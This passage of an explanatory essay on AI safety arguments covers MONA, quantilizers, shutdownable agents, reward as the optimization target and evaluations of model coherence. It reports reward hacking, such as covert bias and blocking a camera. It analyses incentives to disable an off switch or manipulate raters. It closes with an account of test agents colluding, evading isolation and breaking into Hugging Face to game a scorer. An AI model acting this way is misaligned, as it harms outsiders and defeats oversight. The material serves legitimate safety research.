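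With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none. The model had learned to describe Welsh applicants favourably and English ones sceptically. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left the rest of each application alone, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the swap did not change its performance.

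The last environment is a small grid where an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box per run. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With MONA's one-step horizon, it pushed in one box as intended. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent cheated only at longer horizons. Designers of a real system wouldn't know in advance how complicated the simplest way to cheat is.

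MONA's safety depends on the overseer's judgement as well as on the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r^A equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect, the agent's policy is optimal for ordinary long-run reward. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the agent will exploit it just as an ordinary agent would. Something similar happened in the loan experiment when they replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of a frozen copy of the model's decision. The model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

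MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write a program that only lists the expected answers, and an agent could persuade its overseer to approve a bad action. Designers therefore have to keep each step too small to do serious damage, which may be hard when the agent is far more capable than people.

MONA gives up good plans that people don't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move, because no overseer would have approved it. An agent trained with MONA can still exceed human performance. If the overseer scores each action by the future reward a human expert would collect after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

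Competition could discourage companies from using MONA even where it gives better results. In the programming experiment, a company that looked only at the reward during training would have chosen the model that cheated, while one with thorough tests would have chosen MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning is better where success is easy to measure, as in Go, so companies have good reason to use it there. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

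### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, with *deontological* objectives, which score the agent's actions directly. Training an AI to imitate people is one way to use a deontological objective. If an action's score depends only on whether a person would have done the same in that situation, extra metal or energy doesn't raise the score, so the goal lacks scope.

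Even a narrow goal, such as imitating a person, can give an agent a reason to change its surroundings if the agent adds up its scores over a future it can influence. Suppose an AI scores a point each time it does what a person would do in its place. It matches the person 60% of the time in a busy office and 99% of the time in an empty room, where people mostly sit still. Over 1,000 steps, it expects 600 points in the office. If it first spends ten steps shutting itself in an empty room, it expects about 980, even if none of those ten steps match. It therefore has a reason to make its surroundings more predictable, and people tend to make them less so. Developers can avoid this by training the AI on recorded situations, because its actions then don't affect which situation comes next.

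An AI that imitates people also copies their pursuit of outcomes. If it imitates an ambitious politician, it will make plans to gain power. Its plans should be no better than the politician's, which limits the danger from one such AI, but many fast copies working together could achieve much more than one person.

The main drawback of having an AI imitate people is that they can only demonstrate what they already know how to do. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but nobody can demonstrate a cure for the AI to imitate. They conclude that the hope of superintelligence doing what people can't depends on rewarding outcomes.

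Designers could try to keep some of that benefit by letting an AI pursue an outcome under rules that restrict each action. A rule such as "do not kill", applied to every action regardless of its later effects, would stop the AI from killing everyone to prevent future violations. But the AI still has an outcome to pursue, so premise A4 (that restrictions fail against a powerful agent) applies. Kovarik and colleagues describe four ways an AI could get around a restriction: act through people or institutions, build copies or successors that the restriction doesn't cover, dismantle the mechanism that enforces it, or do harm in a way nobody foresaw.

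An AI forbidden to kill could pay somebody else to do it. If the designers extend the rule to "do not cause deaths", they have to specify which distant consequences count as causing a death, and that specification will be imperfect too (A1). An AI that only imitates people is not pursuing a separate outcome, so it has no reason to look for loopholes.

Training can clearly produce imitators, since language models begin by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. Competition gives developers reasons both to rely on imitation and to go beyond it. Many customers need only cheap work of ordinary human quality, which imitation can supply. But developers increasingly add reinforcement learning on longer tasks, and a company that wants its models to beat the best human experts has to reward results.

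### Choosing from the better part of ordinary behaviour

Taylor's *quantilizer* combines imitation with a score for outcomes. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those competent employees might take in a given situation, ranks them by the proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Let P(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. A quantilizer chooses a with a probability of at most P(a)/q, because it draws in proportion to P from a part of the distribution whose total probability is q. If h(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

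$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[h].$$

With q at 1%, a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe becomes at most one in 10,000. The risk gets that high only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. A maximiser, by contrast, would be certain to choose a catastrophic action if it ranked first. The proxy may still omit things people value, but premise A3 fails because the agent doesn't pursue its goal to the extreme.

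Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers quantilizers. It doesn't contradict this bound because it counts reward functions, whereas the bound applies to any single reward function and depends on how rare harmful actions are in ordinary behaviour.

The same inequality also limits benefits. If an ordinary researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Lowering q loosens the limits on unlikely benefits and unlikely harms by the same factor.

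Repeated use also raises the risk. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, compared with about 1% for ordinary behaviour. Quantilizing each step of a three-step plan separately can multiply the whole plan's risk by as much as 100 × 100 × 100, or one million. The bound then allows a one-in-a-million risk to become a certainty, so quantilizing whole plans is safer.

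Farquhar and colleagues object that the right fraction and the right distribution are hard to choose. If designers use an imitation model that gives catastrophic actions a probability of one in 1,000, when real people would take them one time in a million, then with q at 1% the bound on the probability of catastrophe is only one in ten.

Developers can get the same bound by drawing 100 actions from an imitation model and using the one with the highest score. The chance that a catastrophic action is among the 100 is at most 100 times its ordinary probability. Drawing a million would allow a risk 10,000 times as high for a fairly small gain in score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. A company that had to pay for accidents might therefore stop at 100, but one whose rivals were drawing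 a million might draw more.

### No preference about how long to run

Other proposals target A4: they accept that an agent may want resources and try to ensure that people can switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explains why simply giving the agent a bonus for being off fails. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10. The agent resists shutdown to finish the task if being off is worth 5, and switches itself off without being asked if being off is worth 15. For the agent to be both useful and easy to shut down, the value of being off has to depend on whether someone has told it to shut down. The paper also recommends a lexicographic ranking, like the one that puts lives before money.

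An agent that always obeys an instruction to stop may still prefer not to receive one. If nobody asks it to stop, it can finish its task without disobeying, so it has a reason to cut the phone line. Elliott Thornley proved a general result of this kind, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates with six assumptions. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

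In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent prefers three coins in five steps to two coins in five steps. It has no preference between two coins in five steps and one coin in two steps, and adding a coin to either option doesn't create one. A lack of preference that persists when one option is improved in this way is called a preferential gap.

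Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind ignores how likely each run length is. It therefore won't give up coins within a run of any length to make a longer run more likely. But it still wants as many coins as possible for each length, so it may take resources that people need. The proposal helps only if people notice in time and use the switch. The agent could also build a successor that does resist shutdown, although it would have no reason to use extra resources to keep the successor secret.

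To train such agents, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length. In simple grid worlds, the agents learned to collect coins well within each length and to choose between lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural-network agents and large language models. A post about the results, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a test in which four language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. They did so in 5 to 20 percentage points fewer of their answers than models trained with a conventional reward, and in 17 to 27 points fewer in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain. The theoretical agent would never do so.

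Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much performance. Cullen and colleagues measure *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

$$-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l)\,\log_2\Pr(L=l).$$

An agent's *usefulness* score measures how close it comes to collecting the most coins possible in a run of each length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step run, or press a button that extends the run to five steps and collect two. A neutral agent presses the button half the time. It gets the highest possible usefulness score because it always collects as many coins as the length allows, but it averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 2. If the longer run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average 500.5.

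With two possible run lengths, a neutral agent always gets at least half the coins it could have had. With ten, and nearly all the coins available only in the longest run, it gets about a tenth. The agent ignores its influence on how long its run lasts. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be better off for not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, while ignoring how not paying affects his chance of going there.

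Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins are closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. The loss matters less if people control how long the agent runs, because they can choose a long run themselves. It matters more for an AI that works alone for months and has to keep itself running. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't go out of its way to recharge. Companies that sell supervised assistants could accept the loss more easily than companies that sell autonomous ones.

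### Objectives the agent has yet to learn

Thorstad also questions whether an agent needs to be neutral about shutdown. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be bad, and an AI that cared about human preferences would take it into account.

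Stuart Russell and his co-authors developed this idea as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't fully know and learns about them from what people do. This addresses the problem of human values being left out of the AI's goal, because the AI treats its current estimate of those values as incomplete.

Uncertainty can make an AI leave its off switch alone. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 10% chance of being worth −50. If it disables the switch and acts, the expected value is 9 − 5 = 4. If it leaves the switch alone and its overseer stops the action exactly when it would do harm, the expected value is 9. Even if the overseer wrongly stops 10% of good actions and wrongly allows 10% of harmful ones, the expected value is still 7.6.

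The incentive disappears as the AI becomes more confident. With the same overseer, once the AI puts the chance of harm below about 2.2%, it expects to do better by disabling the switch. That would be good for people if its beliefs were accurate. But designers have to specify how the AI learns from people, and they may get it wrong. For example, an AI that attributes every objection to nerves could become confident while people were trying to stop it. Thorstad accepts that his reply to Thornley requires an AI that cares enough about human preferences and isn't badly confused about them. But he thinks anyone who predicts catastrophe has to argue that an AI would fail in one of these ways.

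Another approach is to keep updating the objective with human feedback instead of getting it right in advance. Kovarik replies that this can also be read as a fixed goal of long-term human approval. Suppose people rate an AI at every step, and honest work gets an average rating of 8 out of 10. If the AI can spend 100 steps learning to manipulate its raters, with ratings of 0 during that time, and then get 10 at every step, manipulation gives a higher total rating over any horizon longer than 500 steps. The goal of approval has scope, gain and reach, and it omits whatever people would object to if they knew about it.

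Kovarik's reply depends on the AI planning for future approval. An AI that judges its plans only by its current objective has no reason to seek higher ratings later, but it may have a reason to stop people from changing that objective. If its assumptions hold, MONA avoids both incentives by training the agent to maximise approval only for its current action.

Developers already correct models between versions, and customers generally want an AI that accepts correction, so competition partly favours AIs whose objectives get updated. But consulting people takes time. If an AI makes a decision every second and an overseer needs a minute to check each one, waiting for approval every time slows the AI to about a sixtieth of its speed. A company under pressure from faster rivals would be tempted to let the AI ask only when it was unsure, and an AI that is confidently wrong about what people want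 wouldn't ask.

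## How well the model describes trained AI systems

Developers can choose a reward function, a horizon and a training method, but they can't install a goal directly. They adjust the numbers in a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and any goal the network acquires is a by-product of that process. The reward-function model describes the resulting system well only if the system ranks outcomes in a stable way, acts on that ranking consistently and counts outcomes over a long horizon. A system can do any one of these without the others.

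### What reward does during training

In *policy gradient* methods, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, the system tries an action, and the training program then makes that action more or less likely in similar situations. In the simplest method of this kind, the change to the network is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π_θ(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, R is the return that followed, and α is a small step size. The gradient is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, and R only sets the size and sign of that change. The formula doesn't give the network R as an input, let alone make the network want R to be high.

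Alex Turner, who proved the theorems on power with his colleagues, builds an argument on this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), using the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, the person thinks that the shop is nearby, that their friends are fun and that the slice is within reach. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes those thoughts more likely next time. None of the thoughts was about reward, so the person mostly comes to care about pizza and friends.

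Turner applies this to an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. The AI later learns that the button strengthens whatever it has just done. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again, but it has no reason to want that. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could turn it into a system that no longer puts trash away.

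Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default. Some learning methods provably converge on a policy with the highest possible reward, but the proofs assume that high rewards anywhere in the world eventually influence the agent's choices. Turner points out that if this were true of people, they would be compelled to cross the world for cocaine. A real AI also couldn't find all the high rewards by trying every action at least once, because it would soon destroy itself.

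Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent always gets its reward at the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

These replies show that reward need not become the goal, but they don't rule it out, because a system that optimizes for reward would also do well in training. Turner limits his argument to policy gradient methods without a model of the environment, and he hadn't analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, so it may already have thoughts about reward that further training could strengthen.

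If Turner is right, the argument about agents that seize control of their reward signal is much weaker. Premise A2, that a misspecified goal creates incentives to disrupt the environment, can still apply to whatever goal the agent acquires. An AI that cares about putting trash away has to keep running to do it. In a footnote, Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

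### When the training data fit several goals

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* to the belief that training produces a system that satisfies its objective. They argue that it is almost certainly false of any real system, even when the objective is exactly what the designers want. Let L be a system's average loss, where lower is better, in the situations it will meet after release. They divide its shortfall into three parts:

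$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{L(\tilde f)-L(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_\Theta)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Let f̂ be the trained network and f* the best conceivable system. Of all networks with the same design as f̂, f̃ does best on the training data and f_Θ does best in the situations after release. If f̂ makes mistakes in 7% of cases, f̃ in 6%, f_Θ in 3% and f* in 2%, the trained network falls short of the best conceivable system by 5 percentage points. Of these, 1 point is optimisation error (the gap between f̂ and f̃), 3 are estimation error (between f̃ and f_Θ) and 1 is approximation error (between f_Θ and f*).

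Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative, which isn't quite right. A network whose training stopped early may make mistakes in 5% of new cases when the network that fits the training data best makes them in 6%, and the optimisation error is then −1 percentage point. But their conclusion still holds, because the total can't be negative and will almost never be exactly zero.

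A system that falls short of the best one can still have the same goal, though, just as a chess player who blunders still wants to win. Estimation error matters most for goals, because several goals can fit a finite set of training situations equally well. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program learned to recognise insects from natural photographs. Most of the insects sat among leaves, so the program came to associate leaves with insects. It could fail when an insect appeared on an unusual background, and more photographs of insects on leaves wouldn't have corrected this.

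Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent acts skilfully but pursues the wrong goal. One example is a robot that learned to head for the top right corner instead of the treasure, and still moves there skilfully.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance at what point a flawed goal becomes dangerous. Turner recommends studying what training builds inside the system instead of looking for objectives that are safe to maximise. They agree that the reward function doesn't determine what a trained system pursues. But the danger that Maier and colleagues describe arises only if the system strongly pursues the goal it acquired, and errors in training are not evidence that it will.

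### Whether language models rank outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

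They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². To predict how often a language model prefers x to y, they divided the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation of the difference in utility:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The predicted probability is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is better by 1 on average and both variances are 0.5, z is 1 and the predicted probability is 84%. The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fit more accurately for larger language models.

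Circular preferences, like those of the man with the three pizzas, were also rarer in larger models. In the largest models, preferences were circular for fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose between each pair at random.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. In another test, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. For example, one starting point might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the other a 20% chance. If the endings are worth 1 and 0, the starting points should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So the models seem to value some things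 as means, which premise A2 requires.

Mazeika and colleagues found mixed results on power. Larger models preferred not to gain power by coercion, but models moderately liked other kinds of power regardless of size. Larger models also put less value on futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

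This is the best evidence here for the reward-function model, since the questions are about states of the world and the answers can be fitted by assigning each state a real number. But the method averages over the order of the options, which hides some of the inconsistency it is meant to detect. Suppose an AI system always picks a parrot over a cat when the parrot comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. The average is a 60% preference for the parrot, although the order mattered far more than the animal.

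Forcing an answer also hides preferential gaps, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because a model that picks each of two outcomes half the time could be indifferent or have a gap.

Choosing a letter also has no consequences for a model, so Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions as well, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. Their rankings therefore help predict their answers to open questions, but a maximiser with those utilities would have named that option every time.

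### Whether they act on a goal consistently

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's capabilities for a given goal. Suppose a model can measure blocks correctly 90% of the time and stack them correctly 90% of the time. If it used both abilities fully and the errors were independent, it would build the right tower about 81% of the time. If it succeeds only half the time, a lack of those two abilities doesn't explain the gap. Most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models tested were not fully goal-directed on the four main tasks, which required combining abilities.

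*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a single agent in more detail. The agent coped well when its surroundings changed in ways that left the task equally hard, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task could sway it. An agent with a fixed reward function would ignore such cues unless they carried information about its rewards.

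Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency over longer stretches of work. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time is right on average, so it has no bias, a variance of 16, and an error-incoherence of 1. The total error is the same for both, but only the first model is wrong in the same direction every time.

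The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

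As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

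The share of error due to variance can rise even as behaviour improves. Suppose that in a larger model the squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and the variance from 10 to 4. The error then falls from 20 to 5, so the larger model is more reliable and less consistently wrong, but incoherence, the variance share, rises from 50% to 80%.

Averaging several answers can also reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. With a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 12, for example, averaging 12 answers cuts incoherence from 75% to 20%. This doesn't work for an agent whose actions can't be undone, because it can't try an action several times and average the results.

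Averaging also helps explain why Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grows with model size, while Hägele and colleagues often did not. The first study fitted a utility to many short answers, which describes a model's average choice. The second measured incoherence, which is how far single attempts, often long ones, scatter around their average. Both results can hold because a system with stable preferences on average can still pursue them erratically.

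Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. Their theoretical reason is that only a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions, because developers don't choose systems at random. Developers work hard to train systems that complete tasks, although Hägele and colleagues doubt that this effort makes optimisation easier to achieve than other desired traits.

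A more serious limitation is that bias can be measured only against a known right answer. An AI that cared only about keeping its computer running might answer quiz questions at random. Its errors would be almost entirely variance, even though it pursued its own goal with perfect consistency. The researchers also believe that the tasks had well-specified objectives. The risk argument concerns poorly specified objectives, and for those the researchers expect the error in the specification to dominate as models become more capable.

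### Length of task and length of horizon

Mazeika and colleagues also asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and another amount 1 to 60 months later, to find the delayed amount that each model valued equally. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward n months away has a weight of 1/(1 + kn) for some constant k, rather than the constant discount factor of the reward-function model. The hyperbolic formula fitted larger models' answers better, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

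Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its own plans. If k is 0.1 per month, $1,080 in one month is worth about $982 now, so the agent prefers $1,000 today. If both payments are delayed by another 24 months, the $1,000 is worth about $294 and the $1,080 about $309, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. Two years later, it will prefer the immediate $1,000 instead. With a constant discount factor γ, the agent always compares 1,000 with 1,080γ, so it never reverses its choice.

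Hyperbolic discounting also gives the distant future more weight than its near-term discount rate would suggest. In this example, a reward in 60 months keeps 14% of its weight, compared with 0.3% under a constant discount factor that matches the first month. Mazeika and colleagues infer that large models place considerable weight on future value. But people also discount hyperbolically, and a language model may have learned such answers from what people write. Choosing $5,000 in five years on a questionnaire also doesn't show that a model would work for five years to get it.

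The organisation METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR calls this the system's *time horizon*, which is easy to confuse with the horizon T in the reward-function model. METR's time horizon is a measure of ability, whereas T is the period over which a goal counts rewards. An AI could have a long time horizon in METR's sense and a short T, or the reverse. For example, it could finish a programming project that takes a person a month and value nothing that happens after the program passes its tests.

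How far ahead an AI looks during a task is related to the task's length. Suppose a month-long project takes an AI 2,000 steps. If the AI works by planning, it has to choose its first step partly for what that step makes possible at the end. But it might instead complete the project by habit, doing at each step what usually comes next, so a long task doesn't prove that a system looks far ahead.

If the AI does plan, a long task may be enough to give it a reason to resist being switched off. In the earlier example, the AI has a 1% risk of being switched off at each step and needs ten steps to disable the switch. If it gets a reward only for finishing, it will almost never complete a 2,000-step task with the switch in place, but it will finish about 90% of the time if it disables the switch first. This is true even if the AI cares about nothing after the task, so progress on long tasks matters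 to the risk argument even if no AI values the distant future.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about a week of their activity. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain hidden data, called a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs.

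OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports that this was also the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Others joined to find solutions to particular tasks or gain access to shared computers and accounts.

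The agents had worked out how to produce the right flags within hours. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and fail them for cheating. They attacked another company to solve this problem, but METR understands that OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

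Much of this looks like the risk argument on a small scale. The agents' aim concerned a test score and had nothing to do with Hugging Face, but they broke in because they thought it would help. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but this didn't stop them. However, a pass in an evaluation isn't a reward in training, and an agent with an impossible task can't choose to complete it without a reward. The case therefore doesn't settle whether the agents were reward optimizers in Turner's sense.

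Some agents also risked their own scores to get information for the others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. An agent that maximised its own score would refuse, but one that counted everybody's passes would accept, because the expected number of passes rises by about 3. Some agents arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended, so they were acting at least partly for results beyond their own runs.

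A reward function that counts all passes fits this behaviour, but so do other explanations. Some of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others gave in to pressure, and one agent abandoned an experiment because continuing might have lost it its own pass. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to cooperate with one another in certain cases, so they may have treated requests as instructions. As with the spinning robot, a reward function chosen to fit past behaviour explains little unless it also predicts what the agents would do next.

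One case can show that AI agents are capable of harming an outsider for a test score, but not how often they would. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and METR studied those that used the message board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warns that these agents made mistakes and may have described the attackers' reasoning too charitably. Its investigation didn't cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.
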